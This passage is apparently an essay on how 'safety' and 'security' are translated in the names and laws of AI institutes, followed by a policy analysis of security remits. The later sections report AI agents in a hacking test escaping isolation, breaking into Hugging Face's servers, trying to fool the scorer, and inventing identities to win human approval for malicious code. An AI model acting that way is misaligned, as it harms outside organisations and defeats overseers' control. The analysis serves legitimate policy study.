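INESIA's membership would suit either translation, "safety" or "security". It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. ANSSI deals with attacks, while LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including robots and image processing, which is closer to ordinary product testing.

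French writers could have kept the English distinction between safety and security. The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, called the British, American and Singaporean bodies "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA" in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, that translation would have changed from *sûreté* to *sécurité*, while the French government's vocabulary uses *sécurité* for both. France does not appear to have changed INESIA's name since then.

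### Canada

Canada's federal government has to name its institutions in both English and French. In November 2024 it launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, whose English abbreviation, CAISI, happens to match the American centre's. Its French name is Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (ICSIA).

The two names had already led to a mistake on the day of the launch. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the minister François-Philippe Champagne praises the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", though the headline and the rest of the release use "Safety". Brooks (2024), writing in French for the research organisation CIFAR, quotes the same sentence with the institute's correct French name. Somebody probably translated the minister's words from French without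 checking the institute's English name. Three months later, British ministers deliberately changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of their own institute.

French-speaking officials use *sécurité* consistently. The French release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, the federal industry department, uses *sécurité* where the English has "safety", and *cybersécurité* for protection against attacks on computers. CIFAR's *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'IA* (2024) uses the adjective *sécuritaires* for "safe" in the phrase "safe and responsible development" from CIFAR's English release (2024). *Sécuritaire* is a normal word for a safe car or toy in Quebec, but in France it more often describes law-and-order politics, so a reader there might misread the phrase.

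Canada kept both names in 2026 while it expanded the institute. According to Mondaq's *Canada’s AI For All Strategy* (2026), the government plans to invest C$50 million in the expansion, equal to the institute's initial five-year budget. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), officials promised to "strengthen national AI safety capabilities, and enhance the security of government systems". A French translator who follows the institute's name will use *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security" in that sentence, so readers will have to tell the two promises apart by the other words.

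An agreement between Canada and Britain that October replaced "safety" with "security" in English, a change that a French reader can miss. The two countries had announced a "Science of AI Safety Partnership" in May 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the renewed partnership as one on AI *security*, between the "Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute". The French title of the new statement uses *sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, the same words as in the Canadian institute's French name.

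Some of the content did shift toward security, such as the governments' plan to use channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, for sensitive reports. But they also plan joint evaluations and staff exchanges, which could be described as either safety or security work, and they mention a September meeting of ministers on "AI safety". *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reports that three months earlier, the Canadian institute had signed a memorandum on AI safety with its South Korean counterpart. Canada seems to choose the English word partly to match its partner.

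CAISI's description of its work in *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* includes several kinds of risk under "safety". Among them are impersonation and fraud, which are misuse, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight", a phrase that covers loss of control and perhaps accidents.

### Japan

Japan's institute avoids the ambiguity of *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety, by using English loanwords in its name, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (roughly "AI *sēfuti insutityūto*"). Japanese writes foreign words in katakana, a phonetic script, so readers can see that both "safety" and "institute" are borrowed. The government founded the institute, AISI Japan, in February 2024. AISI Japan still used the name in its annual report of March 2026, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), and in a presentation that July, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

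Japan's nuclear specialists use an English loanword for security, *sekyuriti*, but not for safety. The country's AI institute uses a loanword for safety too, *sēfuti*, perhaps to match its British and American counterparts. Using loanwords for both makes a change from safety to security, like the British institute's, easy to see, because *sēfuti* would have to become *sekyuriti*.

The institute's staff still use the native word in their own writing. One slide in the July presentation gives the "Activity Map on AI Safety" two Japanese titles, with *sēfuti* in the heading and *anzensei*, the property of being safe, in the text below. AISI Japan's annual report for 2024 also alternates, using "AI *sēfuti*" for the policy field and *anzensei* for what the institute evaluates. The borrowed word names a subject but does not seem to have a separate meaning.

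The presentation uses other words for security. A partner's "security report" is a *sekyuriti* report, while the National Security Secretariat, one of the government offices involved in the institute's work, is the *Kokka Anzen Hoshō Kyoku*. *Anzen hoshō*, literally "guarantee of safety", is the usual Japanese term for the security of a state. Japanese can therefore distinguish computer security from national security more easily than English can.

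The institute also has healthcare and robotics groups that work with industry on evaluation methods, so faulty medical advice is closer to its work than to the British institute's. In July 2026, its staff still called the international network of institutes the "AISI International Network", seven months after the network's members had removed "safety" from its title.

### South Korea

The South Korean institute's name is a Korean compound, 인공지능안전연구소 (*ingongjineung anjeon yeonguso*), literally "AI safety research institute". *Anjeon* is the Korean reading of the characters pronounced *anquan* in Chinese. Chinese official texts on AI tend to rely on that one word, but Korean also commonly uses *boan* (보안) for security against intruders, leaks and hackers, and *anbo* (안보) for national security.

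All three words appear in one sentence of ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 몸집 키운다…'AI 3대 강국' 도약 박차* (2026), which covers a reorganisation of the presidential council on AI strategy. A special committee on *boan* is to work with the Office of National *Anbo* to improve the *anjeonseong* (safety) of AI technology and the country's cyber *boan*. The government made a single committee responsible for both security and safety, even though Korean has separate words for them.

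Anyone translating "AI Security Institute" into Korean would have trouble choosing between these words. *Boan* would make the British institute sound like a body that protects computers, and *anbo* would make it sound like part of the defence establishment. *Anbo* is closer, because the British government mostly meant national security. But ministers did not have to specify this in English, where "security" covers both meanings.

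*Anbo* also shares the characters 安保 with Zhao's *anbao*, so a Korean reader who knows the characters could easily mistake "AI *anbao*" for AI national security.

The Korean name was in use throughout 2026. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, gave it in full in a report on a visit to the institute in October. In November 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, interviewed the director, Kim Myung-joo, and used the shorter form *AI anjeon yeonguso*. The director warned that even people who do not use AI can become its victims, which is a safety concern because the harm runs from AI to people. The director also wanted the public to have somewhere to take new worries about AI.

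In English, Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes the institute's task as evaluating the risks of AI models and systems and researching ways to prevent or reduce them. The chart in Korea AISI's *Organization* also assigns the "response to AI risks in national security" to the institute's policy section. South Korea thus added national security to the work of a safety institute without changing its name.

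Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, is headed "AI Safety Institute" in English translation. A minister who wanted to change that name would probably have to ask parliament to amend the act, whereas Kyle and Howard Lutnick renamed their institutes without a vote.

### Texts that need both words

An institute's name needs only one of the two words. Translation is harder when a text uses "safety" and "security" together, as in the "Safety and Security" chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act.

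Its drafters used the two words for different duties. "Safety mitigations" reduce the harm a model may do, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of its training data or blocking dangerous answers. "Security mitigations" protect the model itself from theft and unauthorised access. Protection against misuse counts as safety, so the distinction depends on whether the harm comes from the model or is done to it, not on whether anyone intends it.

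A developer doesn't have to take the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing the developer's. The developer still has to take the safety measures. If a translator used one word for both kinds of measure, readers would be unsure which ones the exemption covers.

French can distinguish safety from security with the words *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but which word means which depends on the field. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security. Aviation reverses this usage. The EU's aviation safety agency is the *Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne*, while EU rules against hijacking and sabotage concern *la sûreté de l'aviation civile*. A French text on AI that used both words would therefore need to define them.

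German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* can each mean either safety or security. German speakers often use compounds to distinguish the two. In aviation, *Flugsicherheit* (from *Flug*, "flight") mainly means safety and *Luftsicherheit* (from *Luft*, "air") means protection against attack, although the words for "flight" and "air" don't themselves indicate this difference. Spanish speakers add an adjective, as in *seguridad física* for nuclear security, or use a related noun such as *protección*. *Protección* is a less exact match for "security" because it also covers protection against accidents, such as that provided by a guard rail.

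The United Nations faced the same difficulty with the adjectives in General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted in March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The French title uses two related words, *sûrs* and *sécurisés*. *Sécurisé* is a participle meaning "made secure", so it suggests that somebody has taken protective measures, as does the Spanish *protegidos*, "protected". The Chinese title begins with *anquan*, which could translate both "safe" and "secure", followed by *kekao*, "reliable", which describes a system that works consistently but may still be vulnerable to theft.

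Japanese officials made a similar substitution. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, promotes "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in English. AISI Japan's presentation uses *anzen* (safety), *anshin* (peace of mind) and "trustworthy", so *anshin* takes the place of "secure". People can lack peace of mind about a safe system, and they may have it about a badly protected one if they don't know the risk.

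| English or subject | Where | Official wording | Literal back-translation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French AI institute | France | évaluation et sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Evaluation and safety/security of AI | One broad word |
| AI Safety Institute | Canada, French | Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle | Canadian institute of the safety/security of AI | One broad word |
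| AI Safety Institute | Japan | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | AI "safety institute" | Borrowed words |
| AI Safety Institute | South Korea | 인공지능안전연구소 | AI safety research institute | Native word, with others available for security |
| Safety component | AI Act, French | composant de sécurité | Safety/security component | One broad word |
| Safety component | AI Act, German | Sicherheitsbauteil | Safety/security part | One broad word in a compound |
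| Safety component | AI Act, Spanish | componente de seguridad | Safety/security component | One broad word |
| Cybersecurity | AI Act, French, German and Spanish | cybersécurité; Cybersicherheit; ciberseguridad | Cyber-safety/security | Same word with a prefix |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy | UN resolution, French | sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance | Safe, secured and worthy of trust | Second, related word |
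| Safe, secure and trustworthy | UN resolution, Spanish | seguros, protegidos y fiables | Safe/secure, protected and reliable | Near-synonym |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy | UN resolution, Chinese | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | Safe/secure, reliable and worthy of trust | Near-synonym that changes the meaning |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy | Hiroshima Process, Japanese | 安全・安心で信頼できる | Safe, reassuring and trustworthy | Near-synonym that changes the meaning |

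The changed meanings in the UN resolution probably have little practical effect. Such a General Assembly resolution does not bind states, and the Assembly explained the phrase as a whole rather than defining "safe" and "secure" separately. It was referring to non-military systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights and privacy. The English text also lists "reliable", so the Chinese title emphasizes a quality the Assembly did want, but it lacks a separate word for protection against attack.

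### When a translation becomes law

The AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and its versions in all official EU languages have equal legal force, so nobody can settle a dispute by treating the English version as the original and the others as translations.

"Safety component" is the term most likely to cause trouble. An AI system that serves as a safety component of certain products, or in running critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, can fall into the act's high-risk category, which carries duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property.

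If a water company buys AI software that monitors its network for hackers, an English speaker would hesitate to call the software a *safety* component. A French speaker could easily call it a *composant de sécurité*, and a German speaker might call it a *Sicherheitsbauteil*, though French and German engineers know these terms from EU machinery law, where they concern accidents.

Legislators dealt with the example in recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. They wrote that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The French, German and Spanish texts have distinct words for cybersecurity, so the exclusion works in those languages too.

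The recital leaves two problems. First, software that serves both safety and cybersecurity is not "solely" for cybersecurity. An example is software that shuts down a pump whenever it receives a dangerous command, whether from a hacker or a broken sensor. Second, if a hacker alarm's failure would let someone poison the water, the alarm arguably fits the second half of the definition, which covers components whose failure endangers people. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot override an article, so a lawyer could argue that the definition prevails. The same argument can be made in English, and the double meaning of *sécurité* and *Sicherheit* only makes it sound more natural.

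If the versions did conflict, the Court would compare them and look to the purpose of the law, as it did in *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), a case about cheap butter for people on welfare. The German text of an EU decision required buyers to present a coupon with their name on it, while other versions required only that the coupon relate to the individual. The Court preferred the less burdensome reading because it was enough to achieve the scheme's aim. A software company therefore could not escape the high-risk rules just by citing the English word "safety", and a regulator could not extend them just by citing the French *sécurité*. Each would have to show that its reading fits the reasons for regulating safety components.

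No court appears to have decided a case on the difference between safety and security in the AI Act. The EU code of practice is voluntary, so it is less likely to lead to such a case, but a regulator checking whether a signatory has kept its promises will still need to know which measures count as safety and which as security.

South Korea does not have this problem, because only the Korean text of the Ministry of Science and ICT's AI act is law. The presidential body is a "Council" in one English translation and a "Committee" in another, but the difference has no legal effect.

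The English and French versions of a Canadian federal statute are equally authoritative. When one version is broader than the other, courts normally start from the narrower meaning that both share. If Parliament wrote the Canadian institute into a statute under its present names, *sécurité* could mean safety or security, but the English word "Safety" would favour the first meaning and weaken any argument for confining the institute to security.

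## What accident and misalignment concerns lose under a security remit

When officials describe an AI institution's task as security, critics fear that accidents and misaligned systems will get less attention. They claim that no one will be responsible for harm that no attacker caused, and that secrecy will replace the kind of open reporting that aviation learns from. They also claim that officials will protect the state before the public, and that risks nobody has yet demonstrated will be ignored.

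Defenders of a security remit reply that it brings money, access to unreleased models and lasting political support. Both sides may be right about different harms. An AI agent breaking into a server resembles the intrusions that security staff already deal with, but a chatbot giving the wrong drug dose or a hiring model favoring men does not.

### Securitization

Some of these fears have a basis in the theory of securitization, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treated security as something people bring about by speaking. Someone with authority, the "securitizing actor", presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, the "referent object". This is often a state, but it can also be a nation's identity, an economy or the environment. If the audience accepts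 the claim, the actor can take measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow, such as special secrecy, conscription or limits on rights. Until then, the actor has only made a "securitizing move".

Buzan and his colleagues conceded that calling something a security issue can win it attention, but they generally wanted governments to treat fewer issues as security emergencies. In ordinary politics, opponents can question a policy and courts can examine it, while an emergency cuts that scrutiny short.

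Peter Kyle's speech in Munich was a securitizing move in this sense. He presented AI as a possible danger to the British people, to how they live and to the country's "sovereignty and stability". But few exceptional measures have followed. The British institute still tests models by agreement, MPs still question ministers about AI, and the government's planned legal changes require an ordinary bill. The United States has come closer to creating an emergency power. Under a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, certain incidents would allow the secretary of homeland security to have a model switched off, but according to The Next Web (2026) the bill was still in committee in September 2026.

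So far, the theory is more useful as a guide to what might go wrong than as a description of what has happened. Buzan and his colleagues studied how people come to treat something as a threat, and set aside whether the danger was real. That question matters here because AI agents did break into a company's servers in July 2026, regardless of what people called it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

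The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym test to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of their isolated environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then entered Hugging Face's. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

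OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

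Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these. OpenAI says that a main cause of the intrusion was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR's investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

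If only people can have intentions, the intrusion was a safety matter by the test of intent, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" in its technical report. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Mondaq's legal commentary *OpenAI And "Escaping" Models* goes further, claiming that the agents had no concept of right or wrong and so did not know that other people's systems were off limits.

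That last claim is hard to reconcile with the agents' written reasoning. Many noted that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Others refused, including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Whether or not the agents understood such words, a defender who treated them as a random fault would have badly underestimated them. In practice, they were also an adversary, and the intrusion was also a security matter.

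If the direction of harm separates safety from security, the incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system damaged an outsider, and a security failure for Hugging Face, which was attacked from outside. The classification is less clear after 13 July, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster, because they could then be classed as either a faulty part of OpenAI's system or intruders in it.

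Data and servers needed protection, so this was an information security problem. OpenAI's account contains no sign that the intrusion injured anyone or endangered a state. National security is relevant only to the question of what similar agents might do next.

People who discussed the intrusion used the vocabulary of both safety and security. The table draws on accounts by OpenAI and METR and on a British government statement quoted in Koopman's *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). It also includes two letters, one to the AI minister from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and one to OpenAI from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026). The press accounts are Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked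 Hugging Face* (2026).

| Who | Words for the event or the work it called for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "Security incident"; "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| OpenAI, 26 August | "Misaligned"; "warning shot"; "loss of control" |
| METR, 26 August | "Hacking incident"; "misalignment incidents" |
| British government, 22 July | "Unintended and unauthorised means"; work to make frontier AI "safer" |
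| Commons committee, 4 September | "AI safety" |
| Casar, September | "Cybersecurity incidents" |
| Reuters, 21 July | "Went rogue during a security test"; "hack" |
| Fortune, 26 August | "Rogue AI incident"; "cyberattack" |

The names of institutions did not determine these choices. After an incident in the British institute's own tests, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the AI Security Institute, told The Indian Express that Britain needed a body "to test the safety of AI". Casar wrote to OpenAI about cybersecurity, but he had responded to the first news by calling for mandatory independent safety testing, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

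OpenAI changed its vocabulary as it learned more. In July it urgently needed to find out which systems the agents had entered. By late August it had studied their reasoning and could discuss why they had entered those systems. Its technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, combined the two ideas in the phrase "accidental attack".

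### Harm without an attacker

Security staff usually begin by asking who attacked and how they got in. If nobody attacked, no department may be responsible for dealing with the harm. The best evidence for this comes from inside OpenAI, in the weeks before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in the hacking test but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

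The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff found that the agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents built a new message board.

The security staff had dealt with a break-in but not with the agents' habit of looking for forbidden ways round an impossible task. OpenAI writes that the broader implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood". It partly blames weak escalation of early warnings, which could happen at any company, whatever terms it uses. But a team that records only stolen credentials and open routes will tend to fix those and miss the behaviour behind them.

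Security methods can also help close this gap. A security team can treat a misaligned system as an untrusted insider, which has legitimate access to some things but is not presumed to behave well. A cybersecurity alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests at the time, but the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Its plans draw on both fields, combining stronger isolation with training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken.

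Comparing an AI system to an insider doesn't help with ordinary accidents. A chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose hasn't accessed anything it shouldn't have, so someone has to check its answers against correct ones to find the mistake. Bias is even harder to detect from a single case, since a rejected job application looks normal until someone compares hundreds of them.

The law is also poorly suited to harm that has no attacker. The Mondaq commentary points out that Britain's Computer Misuse Act refers to a "person" who gains unauthorised access, so the offence would probably not apply to an AI agent. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict OpenAI's staff, because the offence requires intent and they had meant the agents to stay inside the test. This is hypothetical, since the intrusion did not happen in Britain. A duty on developers to contain their systems, regardless of intent,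 would fit the case better. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and TechRadar reported that none of the AI companies involved in such incidents had yet been punished.

### Secrecy and near misses

Aviation safety experts learn partly from events that hurt nobody. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send NASA confidential reports of near misses. NASA has no power to punish them. It removes the names and makes the reports available for study, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Airport security authorities, by contrast, do not publish the gaps they find in passenger screening, because attackers could use them.

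Critics worry that an AI body with a security remit will become as secretive as airport security. Kyle gave them some reason to worry when he said in Munich that Britain would share test results with allies but not the public. Yet in August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to The Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, the institute attributed 17 of them to an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to get a human to approve it. The institute also admitted that it had itself allowed the agents internet access.

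Computer security has its own tradition of openness. People who find a flaw tell the maker first and the public later. OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaws its agents had used, and presented the incident at a security conference in August. Hugging Face published a technical timeline. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's first disclosure that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

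In the Hugging Face case, the main obstacle to openness was OpenAI's control over its own information. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect its intellectual property, it also allowed at most 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report. The agents' earlier behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the breach were out of scope. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested.

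METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, although they stand by their findings. NASA's scheme reduces a similar problem by protecting the people who report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted "NTSB-level access" for neutral investigators instead. The NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions.

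The Hugging Face case also shows how near-miss reports could help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The alert of 27 June was in effect a near miss, since agents were already escaping their limits but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report it to an outside body, other companies could have checked their own tests that week. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that a review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three in which its models entered the systems of real organisations.

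In October 2026 the British government said it would examine how to identify, report and quickly learn from "near miss incidents", according to Eastern Eye. Accounts differ on how firm the plan is. Infosecurity Magazine reports that there "will" be amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that reporting is "still only under consideration", with no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She adds that a reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services.

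Limiting the reporting duty to victims would have made it almost useless in July. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, but Hugging Face learned of the problem only when the agents reached its servers. At best, Hugging Face would have reported after the break-in, and perhaps not at all, because a site that hosts AI models may not count as an essential service.

Other governments have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, but The Next Web notes that this rule may not cover a model that OpenAI built for internal use and never put on the market. Defense One (2026) reports that a US bill would create a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents" and that Hugging Face's leadership supports a standard reporting method.

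A reporting scheme could work under a law named for either safety or security. A cybersecurity law that required developers to report near misses would do more for safety than a law with "safety" in its title that required reports only after an injury.

### The public and the state

British speeches on AI often present the nation as what is at risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when AI's dangers came up in the Commons, Andy Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security". A danger to the whole species would also endanger the British state, so for the largest risks it matters little which of the two a minister names.

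The difference matters for harms too small to threaten the state, such as a wrong dose that kills a patient. The state may even cause the harm when AI is biased, because governments use AI to decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate for fraud. An official whose job is to protect the state has little reason to look for that kind of harm.

The British measures of October 2026 fall between these two cases. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Narayan warned of both "failures" and "malicious use", and that two pilot projects had found more than a thousand possible vulnerabilities in government systems. These systems hold people's medical and tax records, so protecting them also protects the public. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan also promises to examine how to support people affected by incidents with AI agents.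 But neither article describes a plan to test chatbots for wrong medical advice or to check systems for bias.

Narayan told his audience that AI was a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power". He argued that if the state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents. He is right that a state cannot share control it does not have. But state control benefits the public only if people can see and challenge how officials use it, and Buzan and his colleagues thought that security language made such scrutiny harder.

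When Kyle removed bias from the institute's mandate, he left it to equality law, regulators and Parliament, where people can argue about it openly. Given their theory, Buzan and his colleagues would probably have called that the better place for it. But the issue lost the attention of specialists with early access to frontier models.

The promised money, access and political support have also been uneven. The British institute's extra £120 million shows that security can attract funding, but the American centre, whose tasks are also largely about security, had only about $10 million a year and no permanent head in November 2026. Access may suffer when governments treat models as strategic assets, as it did when the White House interrupted British testing. In September the British institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according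 to The Tribune. The institute's new name and the two countries' close alliance did not prevent this.

### Risks that nobody has yet demonstrated

In the June 2025 statement that created the American centre, the Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". Khlaaf, responding to the British renaming, asks instead for "independent safety critical evaluation". "Safety critical" is an engineering term for systems whose failure can kill people. Their makers normally have to show that the systems are acceptably safe before anyone relies on them, but a remit limited to demonstrable risks leaves evaluators to show the danger first.

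Khlaaf objects to a low standard of proof, which an institute could apply whether it is named for safety or security. She does not reject security as a goal, since she warns that rushing frontier models into defence would undermine national security.

A security remit can include risks that haven't been demonstrated, and in computer security it usually does. Qi and colleagues argue that researchers should study how attackers break a model's guardrails even while the resulting harm is moderate, because the danger is likely to grow as models improve. The British institute took a similar approach to autonomy. In December 2025 it reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomous behaviour, but only in tightly controlled experiments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, none of the models the institute tested had shown harmful spontaneous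 behaviour, but it wanted to track such risks early. Seven months after that report, OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

Emergency planners were more cautious than the institute's researchers about planning for a loss of control over AI. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who answered, did not promise this and said the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a "chronic risk". That category is for long-term challenges, while the register's acute risks come with specific scenarios that help officials prepare. A week later, Narayan wrote that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously and that the institute was researching it. The government funded a unit to deal with rogue agents only in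 the October Budget, after several real incidents.

This claimed loss is partly real for misalignment, at least outside the research institute. But governments often tighten safety rules after disasters too, so the word "security" may not have caused the delay. How much officials lose by waiting for a demonstration also depends on what they accept as one. OpenAI calls the July intrusion a "warning shot", though its agents had been evading their limits since May. Officials who accepted near misses as evidence could have acted before the intrusion harmed another company.

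Some campaigners now use security language to keep undemonstrated risks on the agenda. One of them, who wrote a proposed "kill-switch" amendment to Britain's cybersecurity bill, argues in PoliticsHome that ministers should treat superintelligence as "a national security priority". Nobody has demonstrated a superintelligent system. In Buzan's terms this is another securitizing move, but the speaker is worried about a system escaping control rather than an enemy using one.

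None of this helps with everyday errors or bias. Anyone can demonstrate either problem with a few hundred test questions, but a security body may still judge it too small or too far from its mandate.

### The effect of the name

Too much else changed to isolate the effect of the British institute's new name. Ministers announced the name and the exclusion of bias from the institute's work in the same press release. Labour had replaced the Conservatives seven months earlier, and in 2026 Burnham became prime minister and gave his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. AI models changed even faster, and the agents the institute tested in July 2026 could do things its researchers had seen only in controlled experiments the previous year.

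An ideal comparison would be with a second British institute that had the same staff and budget but had kept the word "safety" in its name. The Canadian, Japanese and South Korean institutes kept the word, but they differ from the British one in size and access to models.

The British and American institutes are a better comparison for misalignment. The British institute put "security" in its name and the American one used neither "safety" nor "security", yet in 2026 both published work on agents that act outside their instructions. The agents themselves are a more likely reason for that work than either institute's name.

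The timing suggests that the work on bias ended because of a ministerial decision. The technology did not change in the week when Kyle dropped the subject, and he gave his reasons openly. But he could have dropped the work or changed the name without doing the other, so he may have used the new name only to announce a decision he had already made. Ordinary accidents had no testing programme of their own before or after the change, so almost nothing was lost there that the new name could explain.

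The institute could settle part of this by publishing its spending on each subject for every year since 2023. If alignment spending rose in 2025, soon after the renaming, ministers' new priorities would be a plausible cause, but if it rose only after July 2026, the intrusion into Hugging Face would be a more plausible one.
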